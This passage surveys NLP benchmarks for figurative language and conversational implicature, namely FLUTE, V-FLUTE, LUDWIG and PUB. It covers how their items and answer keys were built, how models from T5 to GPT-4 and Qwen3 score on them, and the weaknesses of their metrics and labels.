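Chakrabarty and colleagues gave each explanation a score *S* from 0 to 100, the average of two automatic measures of its similarity to the reference explanation. BERTScore matches words in the two texts by the similarity of their representations in a language model, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings of similarity.

Accuracy at a threshold *t* counts an item only if the label is right and the explanation scores above *t*:

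Accuracy@*t* = (number of items with the right label and *S* > *t*) / (number of items)

Accuracy@0 is ordinary label accuracy. FLUTE also reports accuracy at 50 and 60, which counts a correct label only if its explanation scores above the threshold. For example, the model trained on FLUTE labelled 198 of the 250 idiom pairs in the test set correctly, an Accuracy@0 of 79.2%. Of those, 193 had explanations that scored above 50 and 167 scored above 60, giving 77.2% and 66.8%.

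### The 2022 results

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained two copies of Google's 3-billion-parameter T5 model, one on 7,035 FLUTE pairs and the other on e-SNLI, a collection of mostly literal NLI pairs with human-written explanations. After they removed the neutral pairs, e-SNLI had 366,603 pairs, about fifty times as many as FLUTE. Both copies learned to write the label and then the explanation.

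For 50 pairs from each category, three crowd workers judged whether the explanation justified the label. "Yes" counted as 100, "weak yes" as 67, "weak no" as 33 and "no" as 0.

| Category | Training data | Accuracy@0 | Accuracy@50 | Accuracy@60 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | e-SNLI | 60.6% | 15.7% | 2.4% | 34.2 |
| Sarcasm | FLUTE | 91.6% | 86.2% | 56.2% | 85.3 |
| Simile | e-SNLI | 61.2% | 22.8% | 3.6% | 43.6 |
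| Simile | FLUTE | 62.8% | 57.2% | 30.4% | 84.9 |
| Metaphor | e-SNLI | 81.8% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 55.3 |
| Metaphor | FLUTE | 73.3% | 55.6% | 23.7% | 80.2 |
| Idiom | e-SNLI | 84.8% | 46.4% | 7.6% | 60.9 |
| Idiom | FLUTE | 79.2% | 77.2% | 66.8% | 83.1 |

Training on FLUTE improved the labels most on sarcasm. The model trained on e-SNLI did worse on sarcasm than one that always answered "contradiction", which would score about 67% if the test sample has the same mix of labels as the full set. Sarcasm is also the category where a regularity in the hypotheses could give the label away, so the jump to 91.6% may reflect that regularity and not a better grasp of sarcasm.

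On metaphor and idiom, the copy trained on e-SNLI chose the right label more often than the copy trained on FLUTE, by 8.5 and 5.6 percentage points respectively, but its explanations were much worse. Only 7.6% of its idiom answers had both the right label and an explanation that scored above 60. Many of its explanations just repeated the label in the form "if A, then not B". Given "The camp life really had energized him" and "Life in the camp wilted him", it wrote that if the camp energized him, he is not wilted, whereas the FLUTE copy explained what it means to wilt. For a sarcastic pair about a wedding with no guests, the e-SNLI copy explained the contradiction with "No one is same as No big deal."

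The e-SNLI copy probably did better on labels because it had seen so many more NLI pairs. Its strength in one part of the task and weakness in the other suggest that the two training sets complement each other, and a later system supports this. *A Report on the FigLang 2022 Shared Task on Understanding Figurative Language* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with two joint winners, one of which trained T5 on e-SNLI, then on IMPLI, a set of NLI pairs with metaphors and idioms, and finally on FLUTE. This system reached 63.3% at threshold 60, against 48.3% for the T5 copy trained on FLUTE alone.

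### What a good explanation proves

The organisers ranked the contest by accuracy at 60 because, according to *A Shared Task on Understanding Figurative Language* by Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, it indicated explanations "of superior quality". Human raters scored the winners' explanations only slightly higher than the baseline's, with averages of 75.3 and 75.0 against 74.4. A system that beat the baseline by 12 points on the automatic measure had the lowest human rating, 71.8. The raters saw only items that every system had labelled correctly, so their scores don't reflect the winners' advantage on labels.

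The measure also depends on how closely an explanation matches the wording of a single reference. Idiom explanations are easy to match because they follow a common pattern ("To know the ropes means ..."). The FLUTE copy's accuracy at 60 was 66.8% on idioms and 23.7% on metaphors, although people rated its explanations about equally in both categories. Because GPT-3 drafted the references, a model that has learned GPT-3's style also has an advantage on this measure. Style cannot explain the whole gap between the two copies of T5, since human raters preferred the FLUTE copy's explanations by 22 to 51 points.

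The model got 37% of the simile labels wrong, so its explanations should often have failed to justify the right label, yet human raters gave them 84.9. The raters may have mostly seen pairs that the model had labelled correctly.

A further test measured whether explanations help a model predict the label. A model that saw only the sentence pair chose the right label for 90.5% of items. Adding the reference explanation raised this to 95.6%, but adding T5's own explanation lowered it to 89.3%. The improvement is hard to interpret because GPT-3 had the label when it wrote the reference explanations, and their wording can reveal it. For example, "It would be hot and humid, not cold and dry" shows that the label is "contradiction".

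T5 writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the choice of label. A convincing explanation shows that the model can describe a good reason for the label, but it does not show that the model used that reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether the explanations were faithful, meaning whether they gave the reasons the model used.

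### Later models on the idiom pairs

Researchers have since given FLUTE pairs to instruction-tuned models, usually without asking for explanations. PUB, for example, turns them into multiple-choice questions and adds helpful or misleading hints to some. The longest series of results covers the 250 idiom pairs in the test set, whose 69 idioms do not appear in the training data.

These results use *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. On a balanced set, a model that always gives the same label scores 0.333. In *Sign of the Times*, Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2024) found that the smallest version of Google's Flan-T5 also scored 0.333. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.820, Gemini 1.0 Pro 0.924 and GPT-4 0.936. The contest entry trained on e-SNLI, IMPLI and FLUTE had scored 0.952. The best result, 0.956, came from a Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters. Flan-T5's instruction tuning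 included NLI tasks, which may have helped it interpret the labels. Phelps and colleagues also warn that FLUTE's test set and its answers have been public, so the models may have been trained on them.

Reasoning has added little. *Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models from Alibaba and Meta with versions trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. These versions write out their reasoning before they answer.

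| Parameters | FLUTE idioms, ordinary model | FLUTE idioms, reasoning version | DICE, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.849 | 0.577 | 0.366 |
| 7 billion | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.710 |
| 14 billion | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.800 |
| 32 billion | 0.914 | 0.948 | 0.873 |
| 70 billion | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.816 |

The two smallest reasoning models scored lower than the ordinary ones, but both had first been trained heavily on mathematics, which had lowered their scores even further. In the larger models, reasoning raised scores by at most 0.034. For the two largest, longer reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers, perhaps because harder items prompt more reasoning.

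DICE, in the last column, uses the same expression both literally and idiomatically, and the model must tell from the context which sense is meant. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.921 on FLUTE but only 0.710 on DICE. In FLUTE the idiom always has its idiomatic sense, so a model mainly needs to know what it means. Given definitions written by the 32-billion-parameter model, the smallest reasoning model improved from 0.577 to 0.663 on FLUTE and the next smallest from 0.812 to 0.864, but neither improved on DICE. The FLUTE idiom pairs thus test vocabulary more than inference, and with scores near 0.95 they no longer separate strong models.

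### Metaphor and surface features

In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested whether models do better when metaphors are replaced with literal wording, as they should if they find metaphors hard to interpret. They used five datasets, including 248 metaphor pairs from FLUTE, and seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Cohere's Command R+ wrote the literal versions. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, did worse on the literal versions than on the originals in every dataset.

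| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, literal version | Edit distance, original | Edit distance, literal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6.1 | 24.2 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12.4 | 35.2 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101.4 | 108.4 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27.3 | 36.3 |

The *edit distance* is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis, so a low figure means the two sentences share most of their wording. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence performance more than metaphor does. In Figurative-NLI, which contains the metaphor pairs from 2021, the premise and hypothesis often differ by a single verb. A model can answer correctly by comparing the two verbs, but the literal rewriting changes the rest of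 the sentence and removes that shortcut.

The evidence for FLUTE itself is much weaker. With 248 pairs, the drop from 87.5% to 86.7% amounts to two items. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B, did better on the literal version, also by two items each. Overlap also does not explain the differences between the datasets. Meta4XNLI, which consists of naturally occurring sentences, has by far the greatest edit distance and the longest sentences, yet Qwen2.5-72B did better on it than on FLUTE.

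Some of the rewritten sentences also still contained metaphors, and others changed the meaning and therefore the correct label. Where the original called a woman Chanel's "muse", the rewritten version called her a model, and a model is not necessarily a muse. Part of the drop therefore comes from Command R+'s mistakes. The best results came from a prompt labelled chain of thought in the study, but the prompt limited the model to a "yes" or "no" answer of at most five tokens. The improvement came from a fuller description of the task rather than from reasoning.

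The study's strongest point about FLUTE is that a model can detect some of the dataset's contradictions without understanding the metaphor. One of its examples pairs "It is amusing to observe the fruits of ignorance" with "It is sad to observe the fruits of ignorance". The metaphor, "fruits", is the same in both sentences, so a model needs only to know that "amusing" and "sad" conflict. Another pair differs only in whether spring came with its "blunder" or its "splendor". Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to avoid such pairs by making each contradiction bear on the metaphor, but at least some remain. Their share is unknown, so it is unclear how far a score of 87.5% reflects an understanding of metaphor.

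### V-FLUTE: figurative images and captions

Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) extended the format to images in *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment*. In their dataset, V-FLUTE, the premise is an image, the hypothesis is a caption, and the model must label the pair and explain the label. Its 6,027 items cover metaphor, simile, idiom, sarcasm and humour, and come from sources that include memes and *New Yorker* cartoons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drafted most of the explanations, and three experts corrected them. The edit rate ranged from 7% for photographs paired with figurative captions to 65% for illustrations that themselves contain the metaphor.

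Scores are F1 from 0 to 100, and random guessing gets about 50. As in FLUTE, the scoring uses thresholds to account for the explanation, but Saakyan and colleagues based them on human judgement. A threshold of 53 best separated the explanations that two experts considered adequate from the rest.

| Model | F1@0 | F1@53 | F1@60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, trained on literal image–text pairs | 54.3 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
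| LLaVA-7B, trained on V-FLUTE with a blank image | 64.8 | 53.3 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-7B, trained on literal pairs and V-FLUTE | 74.9 | 62.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4, five examples in the prompt | 69.4 | 62.0 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o, five examples in the prompt | 79.4 | 69.4 | 56.3 |

The model given only blank images still scored 15 points above random guessing, so a model can predict many of the labels from the captions alone. One reason is that all 651 *New Yorker* items have the label entailment. The same architecture scored 72.8 when trained on V-FLUTE with the real images, so the pictures helped too. Models often gave good labels with poor explanations. The experts judged only 51% of GPT-4's explanations adequate, and its most common error was misdescribing the picture, for instance by saying that a sharp pencil had a blunt tip.

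Two people with formal training in linguistics also labelled 99 of the test items. Their average F1 was 89.1, against 77.3 for the best LLaVA model on the same items. They got every meme right, while the model scored 78.0, and they scored 89.3 on idioms against the model's 49.7. The model did better on sarcasm, scoring 85.4 against their 68.9. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that the sarcasm items may be harder and that the model may have picked up misleading regularities in training.

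The labels are another possible explanation. V-FLUTE keeps FLUTE's rule, and the experts who checked its data were told that a sarcastic claim always contradicts the image. A person who understands a sarcastic caption and asks whether its meaning fits the picture will answer "entailment" and be marked wrong, while a model trained on thousands of V-FLUTE items can learn the rule. The 99 items probably included only about fifteen from the sarcasm set, too few to tell these explanations apart.

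## LUDWIG: yes-or-no implicatures and instruction tuning

IMPPRES, GRICE and FLUTE all trained models on labelled examples before testing them, so a good score could come from that training. Ruis and colleagues tested what language models can do without it. Their test set, LUDWIG, has 600 questions, each with an indirect reply that means "yes" or "no". In 2022 and 2023 they ran it on models with four kinds of training. Models trained on examples that each had their own instruction did much better than the rest.

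### Where the dialogues come from

The questions and replies come from George and Mamidi, who at first hoped to have crowd workers write them. One worker would read a situation, such as a television that has been on for a long time, and write a yes-or-no question about it. Another would write an indirect answer and, separately, what it meant. George and Mamidi list several problems with this plan, including that two workers could picture the same situation differently and that some were likely to write replies that implied nothing, such as "I don't know".

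George and Mamidi (2020) transcribed 500 short conversations from practice material for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and took about 500 exchanges from film scripts. They looked for questions followed by a reply, threw out replies with a plain "yes" or "no", and wrote down by hand what the remaining replies implied. They also collected exchanges with idioms and metaphors from the web and wrote more in the same style.

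Ruis and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they describe these implicatures as naturally occurring, because the dialogues were scripted, not recorded in conversation. TOEFL test writers create such exchanges to check whether learners catch the hint, and scriptwriters need an audience to follow theirs. The dialogues are still more varied than GRICE's, and people wrote them for other people.

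Of the 1,001 dialogues, 718 had an implicature that meant "yes" or "no". Ruis and colleagues randomly chose 600 of these as the test set and kept the other 118 as a pool of prompt examples.

### From a party invitation to a probability

In their standard example, Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he responds, "I have to work." The test writes the exchange out as two texts, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and the model is right if it gives the first a higher probability. Everything before the last word is the same in both texts. If *c* stands for that shared part, then for a model that reads from left to right:

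P(text ending in "no") = P(*c*) × P("no" | *c*)

P(text ending in "yes") = P(*c*) × P("yes" | *c*)

P(*c*) cancels in the comparison, so the model passes whenever it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes" as the next word, however low both probabilities are. This makes the test lenient, but the test can also be too strict. Suppose a model by default gives "yes" three times the probability of "no" after "which means". Juan's reply would then have to shift the odds toward "no" by more than a factor of three for the model to pass, so the model could recognize the refusal and still fail.

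Scores depend heavily on the prompt format. When Ruis and colleagues put both versions in one prompt, labelled A and B, and asked which was coherent, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 71.3% to 59.3% without examples, and from 80.5% to 64.0% with five.

### Six templates and the solved examples

Ruis and colleagues wrote six templates and averaged the scores so that the result would not depend on one wording. Three are "natural" and report the exchange in a sentence, with different names in each. The other three are "structured" and open with a question such as "Does the following response to the question imply yes or no?", then list the question, the response and the implicature on separate lines. Layout alone changed the score of an untuned 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere, which got about 62% on the natural templates and about 55% on the structured ones.

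They also tested *few-shot* prompts, which put solved examples before the test item, using 1, 5, 10, 15 or 30 examples. They drew the examples at random for each test item, because some are more informative than others and their order can change a model's answer. Every model saw the same draw. With two other draws of five examples, text-davinci-002's average moved by less than a point. Most models stopped improving beyond five examples.

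### What people score

Twenty native English speakers each answered 150 items and averaged 86.2%, with individual scores ranging from 82% to 92%. Each item had five respondents, and all five agreed with the answer key on 409 of the 600 items.

On 30 items, at most one person agreed with the answer key. Ruis and colleagues found that the key was wrong for 18 of them. For example, it marks "I'm drowning in work" as a "no" to "Are you busy?" For others, the key gives a reading that most people find unnatural, such as "Leave me alone!" as a "yes" to "You don't remember them?"

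At least three of the five people matched the key on 530 items, so their majority vote would score 88.3%, which is a more sensible ceiling than 100%. To score much higher, a model has to agree with the key on items where most of the five do not, and that would be easiest for a model that had seen the published answers.

### The 2022 and 2023 results by type of training

The four groups of models differ in the training they received after learning to predict text. *Base models* had none. One model, BlenderBot, had further training on conversations. In *benchmark-level* instruction tuning, annotators write a single instruction for all the examples in a data set. In *example-level* tuning, each example has its own instruction, which makes the training data more varied.

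The table shows the best model of each class. All of them are now old.

| Model | Training | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | Base | 54.2% | 61.1% | 65.4% |
| OPT-13B | Base | 61.0% | 60.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3-175B | Base | 57.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| BlenderBot-2.7B | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| T0-11B | One instruction per data set | 55.6% | 47.8% | 47.0% |
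| Flan-T5-11B | One instruction per data set | 60.8% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command-52B | One instruction per example | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001 | One instruction per example | 72.3% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | One instruction per example | 71.2% | 74.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | One instruction per example | 72.1% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | One instruction per example | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

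Random guessing scores 50%, but a model that always gives the same answer can score slightly more. With five examples, the scores of BlenderBot and the 3-billion-parameter T0 add up to 100% on every type of item (76.1% and 23.9% on one, 44.3% and 55.7% on another), as they would if one model always answered "yes" and the other always "no". A fixed answer can therefore score about 53%, and several of the base models did hardly better than that without examples.

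Ruis and colleagues also found that zero-shot scores rose steadily with size across OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and three smaller models in the same series, from 56.5% for the smallest to 72.3% for the largest. By drawing a straight line through the scores of two sizes of each model, they estimated that GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people and Cohere's tuned model 125 billion. These estimates don't account for later changes in training methods. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, now scores about 80%.

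### Why one solved example was worth twelve points

Cohere's tuned model looks like an exception in its group because it scored only 60.2% until it was given a solved example. One example is unlikely to teach a model what implicature is. Ruis and colleagues suspected that it showed the model the yes-or-no format instead. They tested this by giving the solved examples random labels. If a model learns the task from its examples, wrong labels should lower its score.

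| Model | Five examples, true labels | Five examples, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere-52B, base | 65.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-3-175B, base | 68.7% | 64.7% |
| Cohere-command-52B | 75.4% | 73.5% |
| text-davinci-001 | 74.5% | 73.4% |

The tuned models lost one or two points, which is within the variation between templates, while the base models lost between four and five. So the examples helped the tuned models mostly by showing what kind of word should come next, and 60.2% understates what Cohere's model could do. The base models did benefit from the content of the examples, but not enough to catch up with the tuned models.

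### Whether the tuning caused the gain

The best evidence that tuning itself helped comes from Cohere, which offered the same models with and without it. Ruis and colleagues say the two 52-billion-parameter versions differ only in example-level tuning. They also tested a smaller pair of Cohere models.

| Cohere model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, base | 57.3% | 57.9% | 60.9% |
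| 6B, tuned | 66.3% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| 52B, base | 58.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| 52B, tuned | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's models make up most of the group but add much less to the causal argument. OpenAI had not published how it trained them, so they may differ from GPT-3 in data or size as well as in tuning. Ruis and colleagues say this is why they cannot be certain. They base their argument on the one conspicuous feature that models from two companies share.

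The narrower claim, that a separate instruction for each example matters, has weaker support. Only T0 and Flan-T5 represent the alternative, and neither has more than 11 billion parameters. Size alone cannot explain the gap, because Cohere's tuned 6-billion-parameter model beat the largest Flan-T5 with and without examples. But the two models come from different companies and were trained on different text. A proper test would tune one base model both ways, which Ruis and colleagues left to future work.

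Open models, whose developers publish every stage of training, have since made part of this easier to check. Kou and colleagues tested successive versions of three such models on LUDWIG, giving each version the same four solved examples. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on sample responses, and *preference tuning* then trains it to produce responses that raters prefer.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
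|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 7B | 67.0% | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 69.8% | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| Tülu-3, 8B | – | 76.5% | 73.7% |

OLMo-3's score rose by nearly ten points after supervised fine-tuning. When its developers skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base model, the score stayed at 67.7%. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained in a similar way also showed no gain. These results fit the idea that the improvement comes from training on sample responses. However, as Kou and colleagues point out, they compare finished checkpoints, and OLMo-3's sample responses contained long reasoning passages, unlike those used in 2022. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that tuned models did better on average across a wider mix of pragmatics and belief-reasoning tests.

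Preference tuning, by contrast, lowered the LUDWIG scores of all three models by 1.7 to 2.8 points. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), which follows pragmatic ability through the same stages, cites earlier work that called preference tuning a possible "free lunch" for pragmatic competence.

### Writing the reasoning out

Ruis and colleagues then tried chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote five worked examples for each template. The reasoning in each goes from Alice being a cooperative partner, to her reply being relevant, to whether it means "yes" or "no". GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, level with the average person, and text-davinci-003's rose from 79.7% to 83.6%. The score of Cohere's tuned model did not change, while text-davinci-001 fell seven points and GPT-3 without tuning fell more than eight.

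In one item, someone asks, "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" and hears, "You can't rely on it." The labeled answer is "yes", because there is a bus, though an unreliable one. Given five examples without reasoning, GPT-4 got this wrong in all six templates. With chain of thought, it got it right in five, after reasoning that the reply implied a bus that might be late. Similarly, "We are all sold out" sounds like a negative reply to "Do you sell calculators?", but the answer is technically "yes". Part of the gain therefore came from setting tone aside.

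Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, spelled out Grice's argument more fully. Their worked example is very close to Esther's party:

1. Juan's "I have to work late" does not literally answer the question about the party.
2. Esther has no reason to think he has stopped cooperating.
3. He must therefore expect her to find an answer with the help of background knowledge.
4. That knowledge is that work usually takes priority over a party at the same time.
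5. So he means "no".

With this prompt text-davinci-003 reached 87%, against 63% without examples and 71% with plain examples. Kim and colleagues describe this as better than the average person, but the lead is less than one point on 600 items and could easily be due to chance. Their two lower figures are about eight points below what Ruis and colleagues measured for the same model on the same items. The two teams worded their prompts and extracted the model's answers differently, and the eight-point gap is about twice what chain of thought added for this model in Ruis and colleagues' study. Part of the rise from 71% to 87% may therefore be due to an unhelpful baseline prompt.

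### Generalised and particularised items

Ruis and colleagues sorted 217 of the test items by hand. They counted 47 generalised implicatures, such as "Some" in reply to "You know all these people?", and 94 particularised ones, such as "I've gotta get up early" in reply to "Want to stay for a nightcap?" The rest of the 217 involved idioms, rhetorical questions or knowledge of the physical world.

| | Generalised | Particularised |
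|---|---|---|
| People | 92.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4, five examples | 87.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 88.7% | 81.6% |
| text-davinci-003, five examples | 87.7% | 71.6% |
| Cohere-command-52B, five examples | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| BLOOM-7B, no examples | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| BlenderBot, five examples | 76.1% | 44.3% |

People also find the particularised items harder, but their gap was nine points and GPT-4's was 16. Chain-of-thought prompting closed most of GPT-4's gap, with almost all of the gain on the particularised items, where a listener has to supply a fact such as the need for sleep before an early start. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's model came from the generalised items.

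BlenderBot seems to have given one fixed answer, which is right for three quarters of the generalised items and fewer than half of the particularised ones. BLOOM's scores are nearly the same. For weak models, then, the gap between the two sets mostly reflects how the correct answers are distributed. Even Cohere's 77.2% on the generalised items is barely above what a fixed answer would score. Only the gaps for the stronger models and for people are very informative about difficulty, and those rest on few items, since ten points on the particularised set is about nine questions.

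Some items can be answered without context. When Ruis and colleagues showed GPT-4 only the reply, it scored 65.5% with five examples. Rhetorical questions such as "Do fish swim?" mean "yes" after almost any question. When they showed it only the question, it scored 53.7%, so the questions alone do not reveal the answers. LUDWIG does not score minimal pairs, in which the same reply follows different questions, but George and Mamidi give a reply that would suit one. "I've cleared the table" implies that the dishes are still dirty if the question was about clearing the table and washing the dishes, but that supper is over if someone asked whether they were in time for it.

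### The dispute with BIG-bench

BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 tasks from many contributors, also has an implicature task based on George and Mamidi's dialogues. The task's creators dropped the items they considered ambiguous and balanced the answers between "yes" and "no", leaving 492 items. Ruis and colleagues object to the task on three grounds.

Their main complaint is that the BIG-bench task omits 189 of LUDWIG's 600 items. One omitted item is the reply "Is this supposed to be some kind of a joke?" to a request for a hundred dollars. It is ambiguous in principle, but everyone in the human study took it as a refusal. People scored 92.8% on the items the two tests share and 71.9% on the omitted ones, so the omission made the task easier. Kim and colleagues found the same with a single model, which scored four to six points higher on BIG-bench's version under all three of their prompts.

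They also distrust BIG-bench's human baseline. On the easier items, the average rater scored about 82% and the best scored 100%, a gap that suggests careless answers. The rating procedure is also undocumented. Finally, the task was tested only on base models, so the results could not show the effect of tuning.

The argument about ambiguity is sound, because people resolve ambiguous replies all the time and a test of implicature should include them. But it does not justify keeping items with wrong answer keys, and at least 18 of these remain in LUDWIG. Balancing the answers was also a good idea, because a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%.

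### Scores in 2026 and the room that is left

Small open models now do about as well without examples as GPT-4 did in 2023. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, then trained them further without human labels. Each model writes its own questions about implied meaning and discards the half it rates as poor. It then learns from answers that compare what the speaker said with what the speaker would have said under a different intention.

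| Model | As released | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 82.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 74.3% | 80.7% |

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, scored 80.3% as released. The 86.5% is the best of these results and slightly above the human average, but when Park and colleagues repeated the training three times, the mean was 85.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so LUDWIG can hardly distinguish these models. LUDWIG's items have been public for years, and Park and colleagues note that a rival method had trained on an altered copy of them. LUDWIG was the only accuracy test on which that method improved Qwen3-8B's score.

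Kou and colleagues measured a similar 79.7% for Qwen3-8B with the original prompts, or 82.0% with thinking mode on. With thinking off, solved examples lowered its score to 71.9% with five examples and 67.6% with thirty, the reverse of the 2023 pattern. The reason is unclear, but a model that already knows the yes-or-no format has little to gain from examples. For GPT-5 and other commercial models, they report only how much extra thinking changed the score, so the strongest systems cannot be compared with the others on accuracy.

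The released models score three to twelve points below the average person and five to fourteen below a majority vote. Most of these gaps are too small to measure progress with 600 items and a faulty answer key. They are also a poor guide to performance on harder cases. On *DRInQ* (2026), which varies the context around a conversation in a controlled way, people averaged 89%, while most of twelve leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored around 60%.

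## PUB: the test sets recast as multiple-choice questions

IMPPRES, GRICE, FLUTE and LUDWIG each have their own task and scoring, so a model's results on them are hard to compare. In 2024, Sravanthi and colleagues created PUB, the Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark, by rewriting six existing test sets as multiple-choice questions and adding three sets of their own. PUB has 14 tasks with about 28,000 items, 6,100 of them new, and the score on every task is the share of correct answers.

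### The sources and the tasks

The six older sets are IMPPRES, GRICE, FLUTE, Circa, Fig-QA and NOPE, a collection of presuppositions from real text.

Circa (Louis, Roth and Radlinski, 2020) contains replies to yes-or-no questions in everyday situations. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday. One asks, "Have you made dinner plans yet?", and the other replies, "I have reservations at the new French place." LUDWIG would offer only "yes" and "no" as labels for such a reply, but Circa also has labels for a conditional yes, for something in between and for anything else. Fig-QA (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) pairs each figurative sentence with a right and a wrong reading.

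Of the new sets, CircaPlus has 2,500 human-written sentences stating what Circa's indirect replies imply. DialogAssumptions has 2,500 assumptions that experts annotated for everyday conversations. Sravanthi and colleagues built it because earlier collections depended on trigger words, but people also take things for granted without them. MetoQA has 1,100 questions about metonymy, which means naming a thing by something closely connected with it, as in "hired guns" for the people who carry them.

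The last column of the table gives the random-guessing scores from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who guessed each answer in proportion to how often it is right.

| Task | Source | Items | What the model chooses | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circa | 2,500 | Whether a reply is direct or indirect | 48.0% |
| 2 | Circa | 2,500 | Which of five labels fits an indirect reply | 49.2% |
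| 3 | CircaPlus | 2,500 | The same, with the implied meaning written out | 52.9% |
| 4 | GRICE | 2,000 | What a reply implies, from four options | 24.9% |
| 5 | Fig-QA | 2,000 | Whether a reply agrees with a figurative remark | 50.0% |
| 6 | Fig-QA | 2,000 | Whether a figurative "yes" is sincere or sarcastic | 51.0% |
| 7 | FLUTE | 1,770 | Which of two literal sentences gives the meaning | 49.2% |
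| 8 | FLUTE | 1,770 | The same, with a helpful hint | 47.1% |
| 9 | FLUTE | 1,770 | The same, with a contrastive hint | 49.7% |
| 10 | IMPPRES | 2,100 | How a hypothesis relates to a premise (scalar implicature) | 62.9% |
| 11 | IMPPRES, NOPE | 1,800 | How a hypothesis relates to a premise (presupposition) | 36.4% |
| 12 | DialogAssumptions | 2,500 | Whether an assumption about a conversation is valid | 71.7% |
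| 13 | GRICE | 2,000 | Yes or no to a question about words like "there" | 56.0% |
| 14 | MetoQA | 1,100 | What a metonymic word refers to, from four options | 21.7% |

The total of 28,000 overstates the variety, because Circa's dialogues supply three tasks, FLUTE's sentences another three and Fig-QA's two.

The random scores also show that some answer keys are lopsided. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of items for which each answer is right, guessing in those proportions scores *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … on average. This sum cannot exceed the largest share, so a random score of 49.2% on a task with five labels means that one label is right for roughly half the items or more. On DialogAssumptions, which has two options, a random score of 71.7% means that one answer is right about 83% of the time. On the scalar implicature task, the most common answer is right about three quarters of the time.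 A model's average over the implicature tasks thus combines one task on which a constant answer scores 25% with another on which it scores about 75%.

### What the conversion changes

FLUTE had a model label a single pair, whereas PUB shows it the entailing and the contradicting sentence side by side and asks it to pick the better one. The model can therefore compare the two without judging either on its own. FLUTE also required the model to write an explanation, which PUB instead supplies as a hint in two of the tasks.

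PUB turns Fig-QA's sentences into short conversations. In the agreement task, one speaker makes a figurative remark and the other agrees or disagrees. In the sarcasm task, one speaker makes a plain statement, and the other says yes and adds a figurative sentence that may or may not fit. For example, the first speaker calls a book "a quick, entertaining read", and the second says yes, reading it is "a fun little jog". The comparison fits, so the reply is sincere. If the second speaker had compared reading it to wading through mud, the yes would have been sarcastic.

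This is a better test of sarcasm than FLUTE's, where a model that takes every sarcastic sentence as sincere still gets the right label. Here, such a model would take every "yes" as sincere and miss all the sarcastic replies. To do better, it has to work out what the comparison conveys and check this against the first speaker's statement.

The IMPPRES scalar items lost the most in the conversion, because each has both a logical and a pragmatic label, while a multiple-choice question needs a single right answer. In the copy on Hugging Face, for example, "These computers or dresses would irritate Veronica" is neutral towards "not both" under the logical label and entails it under the pragmatic one. PUB appears to use the pragmatic label, since Tsvilodub and colleagues, who reused the items, counted only the pragmatic answer as correct.

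A consistent reader can therefore score well below 100%. In a full IMPPRES paradigm of twelve pairs, someone who reads "or" and "some" strictly gets the six controls right and all six target pairs wrong, and scores 50%. Someone who draws implicatures from the premise but not from the hypothesis, arguably the most sensible reader, misses two pairs, such as the one with "all" in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis, and scores 83%.

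PUB also drops the control-item filter that Jeretič and colleagues applied to presuppositions. It reports one accuracy figure for the whole task, pooling the template sentences with NOPE's natural ones.

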